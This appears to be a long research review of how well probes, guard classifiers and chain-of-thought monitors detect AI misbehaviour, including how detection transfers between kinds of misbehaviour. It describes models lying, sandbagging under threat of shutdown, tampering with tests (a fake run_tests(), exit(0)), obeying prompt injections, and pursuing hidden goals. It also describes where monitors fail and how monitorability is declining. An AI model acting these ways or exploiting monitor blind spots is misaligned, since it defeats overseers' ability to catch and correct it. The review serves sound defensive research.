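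Wording also mattered. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by a question asking whether they were correct. For simple facts, the probes trained on the two versions were almost at right angles by ordinary cosine similarity. Cosine similarity can be misleading, but AUC also dropped sharply at some layers when they applied probes trained on bare statements to the versions with questions. However, adding the question improved some transfer. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred poorly to city facts when both were bare statements, but scored 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to judge them.

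Probes transferred less well to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored 0.57 on statements that required counting across five, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The harder task therefore had a usable truth signal, but the first probe hadn't learned to detect it from the easier task. Probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

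These results are about whether the text a model reads is correct, but a lie monitor has to detect whether the model believes what it writes. A model that can't solve an equation may have no belief about the answer, in which case a wrong answer would be a mistake rather than a lie. The researchers did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so some of the failures on hard tasks may not matter for a lie monitor. The sensitivity to layer and wording is still a problem for any probe.

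### Transfer between kinds of lie

Results on deception itself are often worse. A replication tested probes on five models with 1–9 billion parameters, using the role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work on the original deception probe. The probes had a mean AUC of 0.88–0.91 on unseen examples from the dataset they were trained on, but averaged only 0.468 across 30 tests on the other datasets.

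That average includes some strong signals. In all five models, probes trained on role-play had AUCs between 0.157 and 0.273 on deliberate underperformance. Reversing their scores would have raised the AUCs to about 0.73–0.84, so the probes had learned something that varied with deception in both datasets, but in opposite directions. It may have been the format, since the role-play replies are free text and the underperformance replies are answers to multiple-choice questions. The larger Llama 3.3 70B had also written all the replies, so none of the five models had told the lies that its probe was supposed to detect. The replication is good evidence that a probe can learn the peculiarities of its dataset, but much weaker evidence about how many signals deception has.

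Kirch and colleagues, in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2025), tested probes for eight kinds of behaviour. When the data's domain changed, AUC fell most for the deception probes.

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and colleagues, 2025) collects several types of lie, and matching honest answers, from openly available models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that existing detectors consistently failed on some of those types, especially where the conversation alone does not show that the answer is a lie. They trained their own small neural-network probes on the same data. On types of lie that were absent from training, using a larger probe helped, but reading more of the model's layers did not always help. The result of testing a probe on new types of lie thus depends on the probe's capacity as well as on the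 data.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that more varied data won't solve the problem, in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They got models to lie in 12 settings, for example by telling a chess-playing model that it would be shut down if it played too well. They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer "Did you lie?" These detectors are language models that give an answer rather than probes that read activations, but they face the same problem of recognising unfamiliar lies.

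Training raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On the half of the lie types that the researchers left out of training, it levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely above what the models achieved without training. Combining more datasets did not help. Detectors seemed to transfer between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that falsely denied being able to draw with text characters also recognised deliberately bad chess, since both involve pretending to lack an ability, but detectors trained on other types of lie almost never recognised underperformance.

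Unclear labels may explain part of this failure. About a quarter of the labels changed when another language model checked them. In one setting, a star marked the answer the model was meant to choose, and the researchers counted it as a lie if the model later justified that answer without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues point out that the model may not know that the star influenced it. If so, it did not lie, and a detector that looks for statements the model believes are false would be right not to flag it.

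### Training on many kinds of falsehood

*Telling FIBS* provides the main evidence on the other side. Its training data covers knowing falsehoods from 28 sources. About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately. The researchers included all four combinations of an honest or dishonest first answer and an honest or dishonest reply to the follow-up. The label depends on the final reply, so an assistant that lied and then admits it counts as honest. A probe therefore can't succeed just by detecting earlier dishonesty in the conversation, which is one of the shortcuts that can spoil transfer.

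Some tests involved lies that a reader couldn't identify from the text. In one, the researchers asked a model each multiple-choice question ten times and kept only the questions it always answered the same way. They then hinted at a different answer, supposedly from an answer key. If the model switched, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. For all but the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, the most complex probe separated honest from dishonest replies almost perfectly. Another test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. All four types of probe scored at least 0.98, except on the smallest model.

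Comparing the four types of probe also gives some evidence of how complicated the signal is. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers, while the most complex is a small neural network that combines information across tokens and layers. If different falsehoods had very different signals, the simplest probe should do much worse than the others. On most of the larger models, all four had AUCs within 0.05 of each other at detecting sabotage. Kimi K3 was the exception, with an AUC of 0.89 for the simplest probe and 0.98 for the two most complex ones. A nearly linear signal therefore seems to be enough for some models but not all.

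The sabotage results don't show that sabotage and lying have a common signal, because the probe only had to recognise lies. A follow-up question came after each action, and the answer "No" was a lie only if the agent had been working on its secret task. The method therefore depends on the model believing that the question covers what it did. An agent that replaced `run_tests()` and considered this a legitimate fix could deny wrongdoing without believing that it was lying.

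A model's beliefs can also depend on the role it is playing. The researchers trained one model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to business customers and to deny doing so. When the prompt identified the user as a business customer, a probe caught 94% of the denials at a false positive rate of 2%. But when the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model, in its role for free customers, may not believe it has the goal. If so, a general lie detector could work correctly and still miss a goal that appears only in other circumstances.

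Performance on sabotage kept rising as the training set grew from about 3,000 transcripts to 153,000. However, the researchers drew equally from all 28 sources at every size, so they tested the effect of adding more examples, not more kinds of example. Hopkins and colleagues varied the number of kinds and saw no benefit from adding more, but they had far fewer kinds and used about 5,000 examples in each training run. Neither experiment settles whether a probe trained on 28 kinds finds a more general direction than one trained on five with the same number of examples.

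### Reward hacking in different domains

Deceptive acts all seem to involve the model contradicting something it believes. It is less obvious what acts of reward hacking, such as flattering a user, padding an answer and tampering with a test, have in common.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested whether a detector for one kind of misbehaviour works on another. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The language model can then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The detector is a small neural network that reads the reward model's activations, so it finds a signal in the reward model rather than in the language model that wrote the answers.

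Detectors transferred fairly well between sycophancy and length bias (writing long answers because they earn more reward), with an AUC of 0.75–0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on code was much weaker, at 0.55–0.62. The researchers conclude that one detector can cover sycophancy and length bias, but that detecting cheating on code requires its own data.

Cheating generalised to other kinds of misbehaviour more readily than detectors did. Training a language model to exploit rewards only in coding also raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Two behaviours can therefore develop together during training even if a detector for one is not much use against the other.

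Joint training again worked well when Beigi and colleagues used the detectors to reduce the reward for suspicious answers during training. Without a detector, the language model cheated on 61.3% of coding tasks. A detector trained only on sycophancy reduced this to 48.2%, one trained only on code to 19.6%, and one trained on all three domains to 21.4%. The broad detector worked nearly as well on coding tasks as the code-only detector, but the experiment did not test it on a domain outside its training.

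### Labels and readouts

Even within coding, a poor choice of labels can make a signal seem to be missing. Jiang and colleagues found that probes trained on successful exploits missed mere attempts. CodeBERT, a small language model for code that read only the finished files, failed in the same way. It scored 0.25 at finding attempts when trained on successful exploits and 0.98 when trained on attempts. Since CodeBERT had no access to the agent's activations, the labels must be responsible for much of the failure, so the probes' result does not show that success and attempt have different internal signals. The pattern also appeared in a second monitored model, Llama 3.1 8B.

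The rule for combining token scores can matter just as much. Jiang and colleagues tested two of their probes in a different coding environment without retraining them. The one that gives each token a learned weight scored 0.917. The other, which averages the eight highest token scores, scored only 0.634, although it had done better than the first in the original environment. Both used the same training examples and read the same model. If the researchers had tested only the second probe, they could easily have concluded that cheating in the two environments had little in common.

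### A signal that a task is going badly

A probe trained without examples of reward hacking might also catch it, by detecting the conditions that lead to it. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, started from the observation that people are more likely to cheat when they are falling short of a goal. They had three models write 1,774 short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering lost data. The task went well in some stories and badly in others. No story involved cheating, and they told the models not to state how the task was going or use emotional words. They used the difference between the average activations for the two sets of stories as the probe's direction.

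To check what the direction tracked, researchers gave the models a message saying that a fix had failed the tests for the Nth time and that the run had taken M seconds. The activations moved along the direction as N grew, up to about ten failures, but did not move comparably as M grew. The direction therefore tracked failure and not just larger numbers.

The researchers then gave coding agents tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so the agents could pass only by cheating. In Qwen 3.6 27B, the signal rose over the ten turns before the agent first edited a test, and runs that ended in cheating began to differ from the others about five turns before the edit. The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 honest ones with an AUC of 0.77. When the researchers subtracted a moderate amount of the direction from the model's activations, the rate of cheating on one task fell from 97%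 to 39%, which suggests that the state helps cause cheating. But the amount they subtracted was about ten times the size of the natural rise, so ordinary variation in the signal probably explains only part of the cheating.

This signal is very general in one sense, since stories about pianos helped to predict test tampering. But it marks a circumstance in which cheating becomes likely, and many agents still stay honest. In 73% of the honest runs, the signal at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. A fixed threshold would therefore produce many false alarms, so a monitor would have to look for a rise within each session. It would have to catch that rise before the agent cheated, because the signal fell sharply afterwards. In the running example, a session that ends with a replaced `run_tests()` might show a lower signal at its end than one in which the agent was still trying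 to repair the code.

The pattern was weaker in Gemma 4 31B. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in failing runs whether or not the agent cheated, so it couldn't show which of those runs involved cheating. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues used only one or two tasks per model for this analysis. For now, the direction is better suited to choosing which sessions to review than to deciding whether an agent has cheated.

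### Designing a test for a general signal

If a probe trained on one narrow dataset fails on another, it is a bad monitor for the second kind of misbehaviour, but the two kinds may still share a signal. The failure could come from the layer, the prompt, the labels, the way the probe combines tokens, or a signal specific to the training data that was easier to learn. A builder should rule these out before giving up on a broad probe, and the easiest first step is to pool the available datasets and retrain.

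A probe trained on several kinds of misbehaviour pooled together needs to be tested on kinds it has never seen. With ten kinds, the builder can train ten probes, leaving out a different kind each time, and test each probe on the missing one. Repeating this with fewer kinds in the training data, but the same number of examples, would show whether variety itself helps. If the AUC on missing kinds rises with variety, a general signal probably exists and more kinds are worth collecting. If it stays near 0.5, the pooled probe is probably just a combination of narrow ones. The missing kind should also differ in format from the others, or a probe may score well by detecting a shared format such as multiple-choice answers.

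If a probe still detects a serious threat poorly when that threat is left out of training, the operator needs examples of it. The operator can add them to the pooled data, which reduced accuracy on known kinds only slightly in the experiments on truth and on reward hacking, or use them to train a separate narrow probe with its own threshold. Ying and colleagues recommend training on the most diverse data possible, but warn that a new kind of deception may still escape detection. A good average score on the left-out kinds can't rule this out, because those kinds were already known.

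## Whether text classifiers catch threats outside their categories

Like probes, guards have difficulty with unfamiliar threats, but their targets are easier to inspect because their developers write them down. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) traces the usual design to Meta's Llama Guard. The guard receives a text and a list of hazard categories, and outputs the categories that the text violates. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories by default. Qwen3Guard labels text "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", the last for content that is harmful in some contexts.

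Pramod and colleagues scored the guards by the probability of "unsafe" as a share of the total probability of all the possible answers. For Qwen3Guard, they also counted half the probability of "controversial" as unsafe.

A guard can miss a threat outside its categories because it checks the text only against those categories. Suppose an agent is sorting its user's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the latest invoice to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the record contains an invoice, an address and a covering note, none of which is violent, hateful or sexual. The harm comes from the agent acting on an instruction its user never gave. To detect it, the guard would need a category about who gave the instruction.

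The guards' input format makes this harder. Both guards are designed for conversations in which a user and an assistant take turns, but an agent's record also contains messages from tools. Llama Guard 4 returns an error on such a record, and Qwen3Guard drops the tool messages without warning. Pramod and colleagues had to label the tool outputs and move them into the user's turns before testing either guard.

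### How closely guards follow their lists

A single guard's accuracy can vary widely between kinds of harm. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 prompts in eight categories. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent prompts, 33% of the hate speech and 12% of the profanity. MetaHateBERT, a small classifier designed for hate speech, caught 4% of the violent prompts and only 20% of the hate speech, so its narrow design did not make it accurate on its own target.

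Pramod and colleagues cite this study as evidence that guards are limited to the categories on their lists. The figures fit that view but do not establish it, because Harsh and colleagues did not check whether the threats each guard missed fell outside its own categories. Guards with more categories did not consistently have higher recall. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 84%, with 10 categories, while Llama Guard 4 caught 33% with 14 and Nvidia's Nemotron guard caught 77% with 23.

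Some of the differences come from how strict a guard is within a category. Qwen3Guard's recall was 84% when the researchers counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. When they counted it as safe, recall fell to 47% and precision rose from 69% to 89%. About 85% of the prompts also came from a dataset whose labels depend on an automatic toxicity score. A guard built to stop dangerous requests might let a rude sentence through because its makers didn't consider rudeness unsafe.

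Removing topics from a guard's training is a more direct test. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an experiment that left out four randomly chosen risk topics. Accuracy dropped notably on only one of them, copyright violations, where it was 62.2%. A guard can therefore sometimes catch threats on topics missing from its training. Many harmful requests probably resemble one another, whereas a request to copy a book looks like an ordinary request. The risk of a miss should be greatest for unlisted threats that look like normal use, such as the forwarded invoice.

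*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that combining very different criteria in a single guard model can blur the boundaries between them. Its alternative, RouteGuard, sends each case to a specialised guard. RouteGuard consistently outperformed single guards on a benchmark of 32,460 conversations with 15 unsafe categories, and adapted well to newly added kinds of threat. This supports using several narrow monitors, although the router still has to send unfamiliar cases to the right guard.

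### A benchmark with two kinds of attack

Pramod and colleagues' benchmark tests monitors on about 6,200 transcripts of agents doing tasks. The attacks are either prompt injections, like the emailed instruction to forward an invoice, or decomposition attacks, in which the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent.

For decomposition, the researchers took 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones from an existing dataset. Each harmful task had 3 to 13 requests. The language model Gemma 4 26B-A4B wrote the agent's replies and invented the tools' outputs, so no tool ran. The researchers also made a harder version of each harmful transcript by inserting unrelated harmless requests between the harmful steps.

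The prompt injection transcripts began as recorded runs of AgentDojo, a standard test of agents, which Gemma then continued. The agent obeys the planted instruction in 1,881 of these transcripts and ignores it in 947. The remaining 1,644 transcripts in the benchmark end with the agent refusing to continue a decomposition attack.

Of the 17 monitor configurations, 14 were prompts for ordinary language models and three were guard set-ups. With some prompts, the monitor judged how malicious the tasks' overall intention was. With others, it judged how malicious the agent's latest action was, using the rest of the conversation only as context. The table shows the guards and three of the prompts, which were run with Gemma as the monitor. The results are for the easier version of the decomposition attacks, and recall is measured at a false positive rate of at most 10%.

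| Monitor | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection | Recall, injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the latest agent message, judges the action | 0.909 | 0.921 | 82% |
| Reads the whole conversation, judges the intention of the tasks | 0.961 | 0.521 | No usable threshold |
| Reads the whole conversation, judges the latest action | 0.953 | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, own categories | 0.913 | 0.803 | 49% |
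| Llama Guard 4, benchmark's policy list | 0.928 | 0.802 | 52% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.897 | 0.634 | 24% |

The monitor that judged the intention of the tasks did best on decomposition but hardly better than guessing on injection. Every injection transcript contains the planted instruction, and the monitor reacted to it even when the agent ignored it. It gave the maximum score to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so any threshold that raised alerts at all had a false positive rate of at least 63%.

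Asking about the agent's action rather than its intention solved most of this problem. All nine monitoring models that ran both whole-conversation prompts did better on injection when they judged the action. Qwen3.5 2B, the smallest model, gained the least, scoring 0.814 on actions and 0.711 on intentions. Another design, in which one model call picks out suspicious quotations and another scores them, reached an AUC of 0.990.

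The guards lost accuracy on injection but did not fail completely. To check whether the awkward input format was responsible, the researchers gave every message in a sample of transcripts its own turn. This lowered the AUC on injection by less than 0.02. They attribute the loss to the guards having no category for this threat. The new policy list did not change the result on injection, but this doesn't show whether a category written for injection would have helped.

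### What the monitor judges

This result complicates the choice between broad and narrow monitors because the successful and unsuccessful prompts were equally general. Both concerned malice without specifying an attack or harm, but they differed in whether the monitor judged the content of the conversation or the agent's conduct.

Another comparison comes closer to separating the effect of breadth from the effect of what is being judged. The researchers began with a prompt that asked whether a series of user and tool messages was malicious. One variant added a guideline listing categories of harm. Another included the agent's messages and asked about its latest action.

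| Prompt | AUC on injection, Gemma 4 26B | AUC on injection, Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Judges user and tool messages | 0.511 | 0.617 |
| Same, with a list of harms | 0.504 | 0.548 |
| Judges the agent's latest action | 0.852 | 0.987 |

Listing harms did not help on injection, and on decomposition it changed the AUC by less than 0.01. Judging the action helped a lot. Part of that gain could come from having the agent's messages as input, but the intention monitor in the earlier table also received them and still failed.

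Pramod and colleagues interpret the failure as overspecialisation, since the weak prompts came from work on decomposition attacks. The prompts were broadly worded, so the specialisation was in their assumption that a malicious conversation has a malicious user and a compliant agent. A narrow monitor could make the same mistake. If its target were "an instruction planted in a tool result", it would flag an agent that noticed the instruction and ignored it. A monitor that searches a conversation for a fake `run_tests()` would flag a user who pastes in the faulty file and asks the agent to fix it.

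The harmless injection transcripts all contain a failed attack, so the content monitors' AUC of about 0.5 means they were roughly at chance in telling successful injections from failed ones. They would probably have scored much better if the harmless transcripts had contained no planted instructions. How serious this failure is depends on what the operator wants to know. A security team might want an alert about every attempted attack, and would count flags on failed attacks as correct.

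### Flags on refusals and flags at the wrong time

The monitors that judged actions also raised false alarms when the agent behaved well. To test this, the researchers copied decomposition transcripts up to a chosen point and ended each copy with a refusal. In the strictest version, the agent refused just before its first harmful action. On most models, the action monitors flagged 28–48% of these transcripts, at thresholds that flagged no more than 10% of ordinary harmless ones.

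The action monitors had already flagged the agent's preparatory steps and almost never flagged the refusal itself. The intention monitor flagged 82–99% of the transcripts on the nine models with a usable threshold, and on most models it gave the refusal an average score of 8.0–9.3 out of 10. A refusal names the suspected crime, which a monitor for malicious intent can treat as confirmation. The user in these transcripts was pursuing a harmful goal, so an alert might still interest an operator. Pramod and colleagues count it as false because the agent did nothing harmful and someone would still have to review the alert.

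They also measured whether monitors raised the alert at the right time. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls within the period that begins when the agent commits to its first concretely harmful action and ends with the tool call that achieves the overall goal. In the example of the password-stealing email, this period runs from message 25 to message 68.

Most of the prompted monitors caught 78–96% of the decomposition attacks somewhere in the transcript, but even the best monitor placed its first flag within the period in only 50% of cases. That figure used a threshold chosen on the test data. With a threshold set beforehand on separate harmless transcripts, the same monitor's figure was 38%. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. An early flag can still prevent the harm, but it interrupts an agent that has not yet done anything harmful.

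The labels make the timing of the flags look worse than it is. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation that their labelling rules exclude, such as drafting a fraudulent email. Two were on actions that were already harmful, and one was unfounded. A language model had marked where the harm began, and a different model that repeated the task on 40 transcripts chose the same message in 27. On injection attacks, where the harmful period usually lasts only two messages, the monitor that judged actions with the whole conversation as context placed 95% of its first flags correctly.

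One Gemma model wrote almost all the agent behaviour, so real agents may be harder for the monitors to judge. A 10% false positive rate is also a very lenient limit. At 2%, five of the six combinations of attack and core prompt had no usable threshold with Gemma as the monitor, partly because it gave the highest scores to too many harmless transcripts.

### Policies supplied at the time of use

If a guard could apply any written policy, an operator could broaden or narrow its target by editing the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two openly available models built for this purpose. OpenAI trained them to reason from a supplied policy and then label content.

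In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once and got credit only if it labelled the content correctly under all of them. The larger safeguard model succeeded in 46.3% of cases, compared with 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking and 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from, so training a model to follow policies helped. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better, and it suggests considering a dedicated classifier for more complex risks. The safeguard models are also slow and expensive, which makes it difficult to run them on all of a platform's content. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its similar internal model reads.

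Alfano and colleagues' cyber probe found more harmful segments than Kimi K3, which had the same policy in its prompt. Training on labelled data may also partly explain this difference.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models follow unfamiliar policies. The researchers wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models which rules the conversation broke. The simplest policies contain independent rules. The next level adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that applies only if the user mentions location data. The hardest policies express similar rules in invented concepts, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. The table shows the share of cases in which the larger safeguard model and GPT-5.5, a leading general model when the study appeared, identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

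| Policy | Safeguard, whole policy | Safeguard, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 16 independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| About 29 rules with exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| About 33 rules in invented concepts | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 12.1% |

Exact agreement is a demanding measure. If a model judged each of 16 rules correctly 94% of the time, with independent errors, it would get the whole set right in 0.94¹⁶ ≈ 37% of cases, so the safeguard model's 38.6% is compatible with good judgement on individual rules. The conversations broke five to seven rules on average, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would flag a conversation that broke none.

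The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is more worrying because real policies have exceptions. Asking the guard about one rule at a time recovered most of the loss. This effectively turns one guard into many narrow monitors without retraining, but checking a policy of 29 rules then takes 29 calls. The researchers had also organised the relevant parts of the policy for each question, and an operator would have to do the same to get this benefit.

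Many mistakes on the simplest policies came from matching words without checking who had said what. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim as the chatbot's own view when the chatbot had attributed it to someone else or denied it. The content monitors in Pramod and colleagues' benchmark made a similar mistake when they blamed an agent for an instruction it had ignored.

A guard that accepts a policy may still apply it poorly. On the simplest policies, one rule at a time, two other guards that Zhang and colleagues tested, DynaGuard-8B and ShieldLM-14B, found the exact set in 6.5% and 0% of cases. Training on some policies may also not help much with others. In *UniGuard* (2026), adding safety policies from one benchmark to a small guard's training data raised its score on that benchmark from 64.78 to 70.26, but improved its scores on two others only slightly.

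Some guards combine both approaches. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard with 28 built-in categories that operators can extend, narrow or redefine while it is in use. An operator could keep the familiar categories and add one for planted instructions. Swapping Llama Guard 4's category list raised recall on decomposition attacks from 83% to 89% without retraining, which offers modest support for this kind of editing. The swap also shows that an edit helps only with the threats the new wording covers.

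### Probes whose target is set in words

A probe's weights normally fix its target, but an operator can change the activations it reads by adding an instruction. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) examines a method in which software appends a short instruction to the user's message, reads the activations as the monitored model processes the instruction, and then discards it. The model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation. Tillman and Mossing found in 2025 that instructions describing the monitoring task improved probes on unfamiliar data.

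The improvement could come from the criterion named in the instruction, or simply from making the model classify the text. To separate these explanations, *Prompted to Discriminate* compares instructions that each isolate one ingredient. The distinction matters for changing a probe's breadth because, if the improvement comes from the criterion, an operator might redirect the probe from cyberattacks to fraud by changing a few words. If it comes mostly from the act of classifying, the new words would make little difference and the original training labels would still determine what the probe detects.

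*GAVEL* (2026) takes a more modular approach, using activations to detect small components of behaviour and logical rules to combine them. For example, a rule could raise an alert if an agent is both editing a test function and assuring the user that the tests passed. An operator could broaden this rule by dropping a condition or narrow it by adding one. The paper presents this approach as more precise and flexible than detectors for misuse in general. Operators can edit the rules freely, but a threat that involves a new component would still need a new detector.

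With the lie probes in *Telling FIBS*, the wording of the follow-up question determines which misdeed the agent has to admit or deny. An operator can broaden or narrow the question without retraining the probe, but needs new labelled transcripts to check each wording and set its threshold.

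## Whether a monitor that reads reasoning must be told what to look for

An operator can turn a broad chain-of-thought monitor into a narrow one by rewriting a sentence of its prompt to describe the specific misbehaviour to look for. Without that description, the monitor has to both detect the act and classify it as wrong.

An operator watching the coding agent from the running example might choose one of these prompts:

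1. "Did the agent do anything its user would object to?"
2. "Did the agent try to earn a high score without doing the task?"
3. "Did the agent replace, edit or bypass the function `run_tests()`?"

The table shows what each would do if the monitor applied it perfectly.

| What the agent's reasoning describes | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying a `run_tests()` that checks nothing | Caught | Caught | Caught |
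| Hard-coding the outputs that the tests expect | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Posting the user's private code on a public site to get help | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Replacing `run_tests()` because the user asked for it | Ignored | Ignored | False alarm |

Real monitors don't apply prompts perfectly, and the first prompt leaves the most room for error. If the user wrote only "make the tests pass", the monitor has to predict whether they would object to a fake test function. The third prompt requires almost no judgement, so a monitor using it can't distinguish cheating from doing what the user requested. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, breadth also mattered less than whether the prompt was about the agent's action or the intention behind the conversation.

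### Direct comparisons of prompts

Few experiments measure the effect of making a monitor's prompt more or less general. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) reports one, in which the monitors read a log of an agent's actions but not its reasoning. The agent had to match four orders with delivery records. It could see a score, the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete, and could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or marking orders complete without evidence.

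The narrow prompt defined manipulation as those two acts only. The broader prompt defined it as any action that raises the visible score without matching progress, and gave the two acts as examples. The monitors also received a summary of how each action had changed the list. The table shows the results for 14 episodes in which the agent tried to cheat and 35 in which it failed honestly.

| Monitor and prompt | Cheats caught | Honest failures flagged |
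|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two named acts | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, defined by effect | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two named acts | 6 of 14 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, defined by effect | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Llama caught more cheats with the narrow prompt but also flagged most honest failures, while Gemini caught more cheats with the broader prompt. Gemini's gain was only three episodes, and it shrank to one (11 against 10) when the monitor was given the log without the summary. Gemini's AUC was slightly lower with the broader prompt (0.80 against 0.84), so that prompt did not help it rank cheats above honest failures. The prompts also differed in other ways. For example, the narrow one included a checklist, and the broader one included a separate question about whether the agent had finished the task.

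A more revealing test used a trick that neither prompt mentioned. An agent that has properly finished two of its four orders scores 50%. If it adds two orders that nobody asked for and completes those as well, it has finished four of six and scores 67%. Only the broader definition covers this trick, yet Gemini flagged none of 25 such episodes with either prompt. Of its 100 explanations, 82 mentioned the extra orders, but it treated them as a sign of unfinished work and did not connect them to the higher score.

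Llama flagged all 25 episodes when it read the plain log, and none of 25 honest failures that looked similar. But every explanation it gave wrongly claimed that the agent had removed required orders. A program with two rules caught all 14 known cheats and none of the new ones. All the new episodes came from one scripted agent. Gemini ran with minimal reasoning of its own, so a monitor that reasons for longer might do better. Kezendirane suggests asking the monitor to recompute the score without the questionable action, which nobody has tried in this setting.

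In this experiment, a general instruction allowed the monitor to flag an unfamiliar trick but did not supply the reasoning needed to recognise it. Larger tests of broad prompts also show uneven results. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) asked 22 language models whether a response contained any form of misbehaviour. The models were best at noticing plain safety violations and often missed sycophancy. Asking them to quote evidence reduced the misses on safety violations but sharply increased false alarms, and it helped little with sycophancy, where the evidence tends to be spread through the text.

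Yang and colleagues also tried training monitors on examples of what to look for. After they trained a small Qwen model to recognise insecure code, the share of insecure code it missed fell from 59% to zero, but it missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model had exploited a loophole in its task. A monitor trained on the full set of examples still missed 70% of unfamiliar loophole cases, compared with 49% before any training.

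A general prompt can perform about as well as the alternatives. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on agents that secretly pursue their own aims, includes a search over 15 candidate prompts. The search selected one about "pursuit of unauthorized objectives or conflicts with the intended task goals". Several others performed about as well, and no pairing of prompt and model was clearly the best.

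*Hodoscope* (2026) goes further and uses no target at all. The system ranks behaviours for a human reviewer to examine, without judging whether any of them is misbehaviour. The paper measures success by how many actions the reviewer has to read before finding a real problem. An operator could use the list to discover a new trick and then write a specific prompt for it.

### OpenAI's 2025 monitor for coding agents

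The idea of reading an agent's reasoning for signs of cheating became prominent in March 2025, when Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied models learning to code by reinforcement learning. Some learned to end the program with `exit(0)`, which signals success before the tests have finished, or to raise a `SkipTest` exception, which makes the testing tool skip a test.

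The monitor was another language model, GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues describe its task as detecting hacking in the agent's record, for instance the presence of `exit(0)`. This is closest to the second sample prompt, because the researchers told the monitor to look for one category of misbehaviour in a setting where they already knew some of the tricks. It detected reward hacking better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions. Reasoning helps because many ordinary programs also end with `exit(0)`, and a stated plan to avoid the tests makes it clear that the agent is cheating.

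That result is a less reliable guide to newer models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what developers have reported about their latest systems. OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" in GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, although its reasoning was still legible. Taylor and colleagues at AISI reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

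Reading the reasoning still has some use. After OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

### Tests in which the monitor knows the property

Guan, Wang and colleagues built a much wider set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which first appeared in December 2025. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, ran six of them on twelve models. The tests are of three kinds.

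- **Intervention tests** add something to the prompt that changes the model's behaviour, such as a hint about the answer to a science question. The monitor has to work out from the reasoning whether the hint had an influence.
- **Process tests** check whether the reasoning contains the steps needed for a solution. In one, the monitor identifies the theorems that a model used to solve a physics problem.
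- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to predict something about the final answer. For example, the researchers ask about a chart but remove the image, and the monitor predicts whether the model will admit that the chart is missing or pretend to have read it.

In all six, the monitor reads the reasoning and some context from the task, but not the final answer, and is told which property to look for. Duzan and Stickland (2026) adopted the intervention design in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* and gave the monitor a description of the exact influence. For the harmless comparison cases, they did as Guan and colleagues had done and told the monitor that an influence was present when it was not, to see whether it would raise a false alert.

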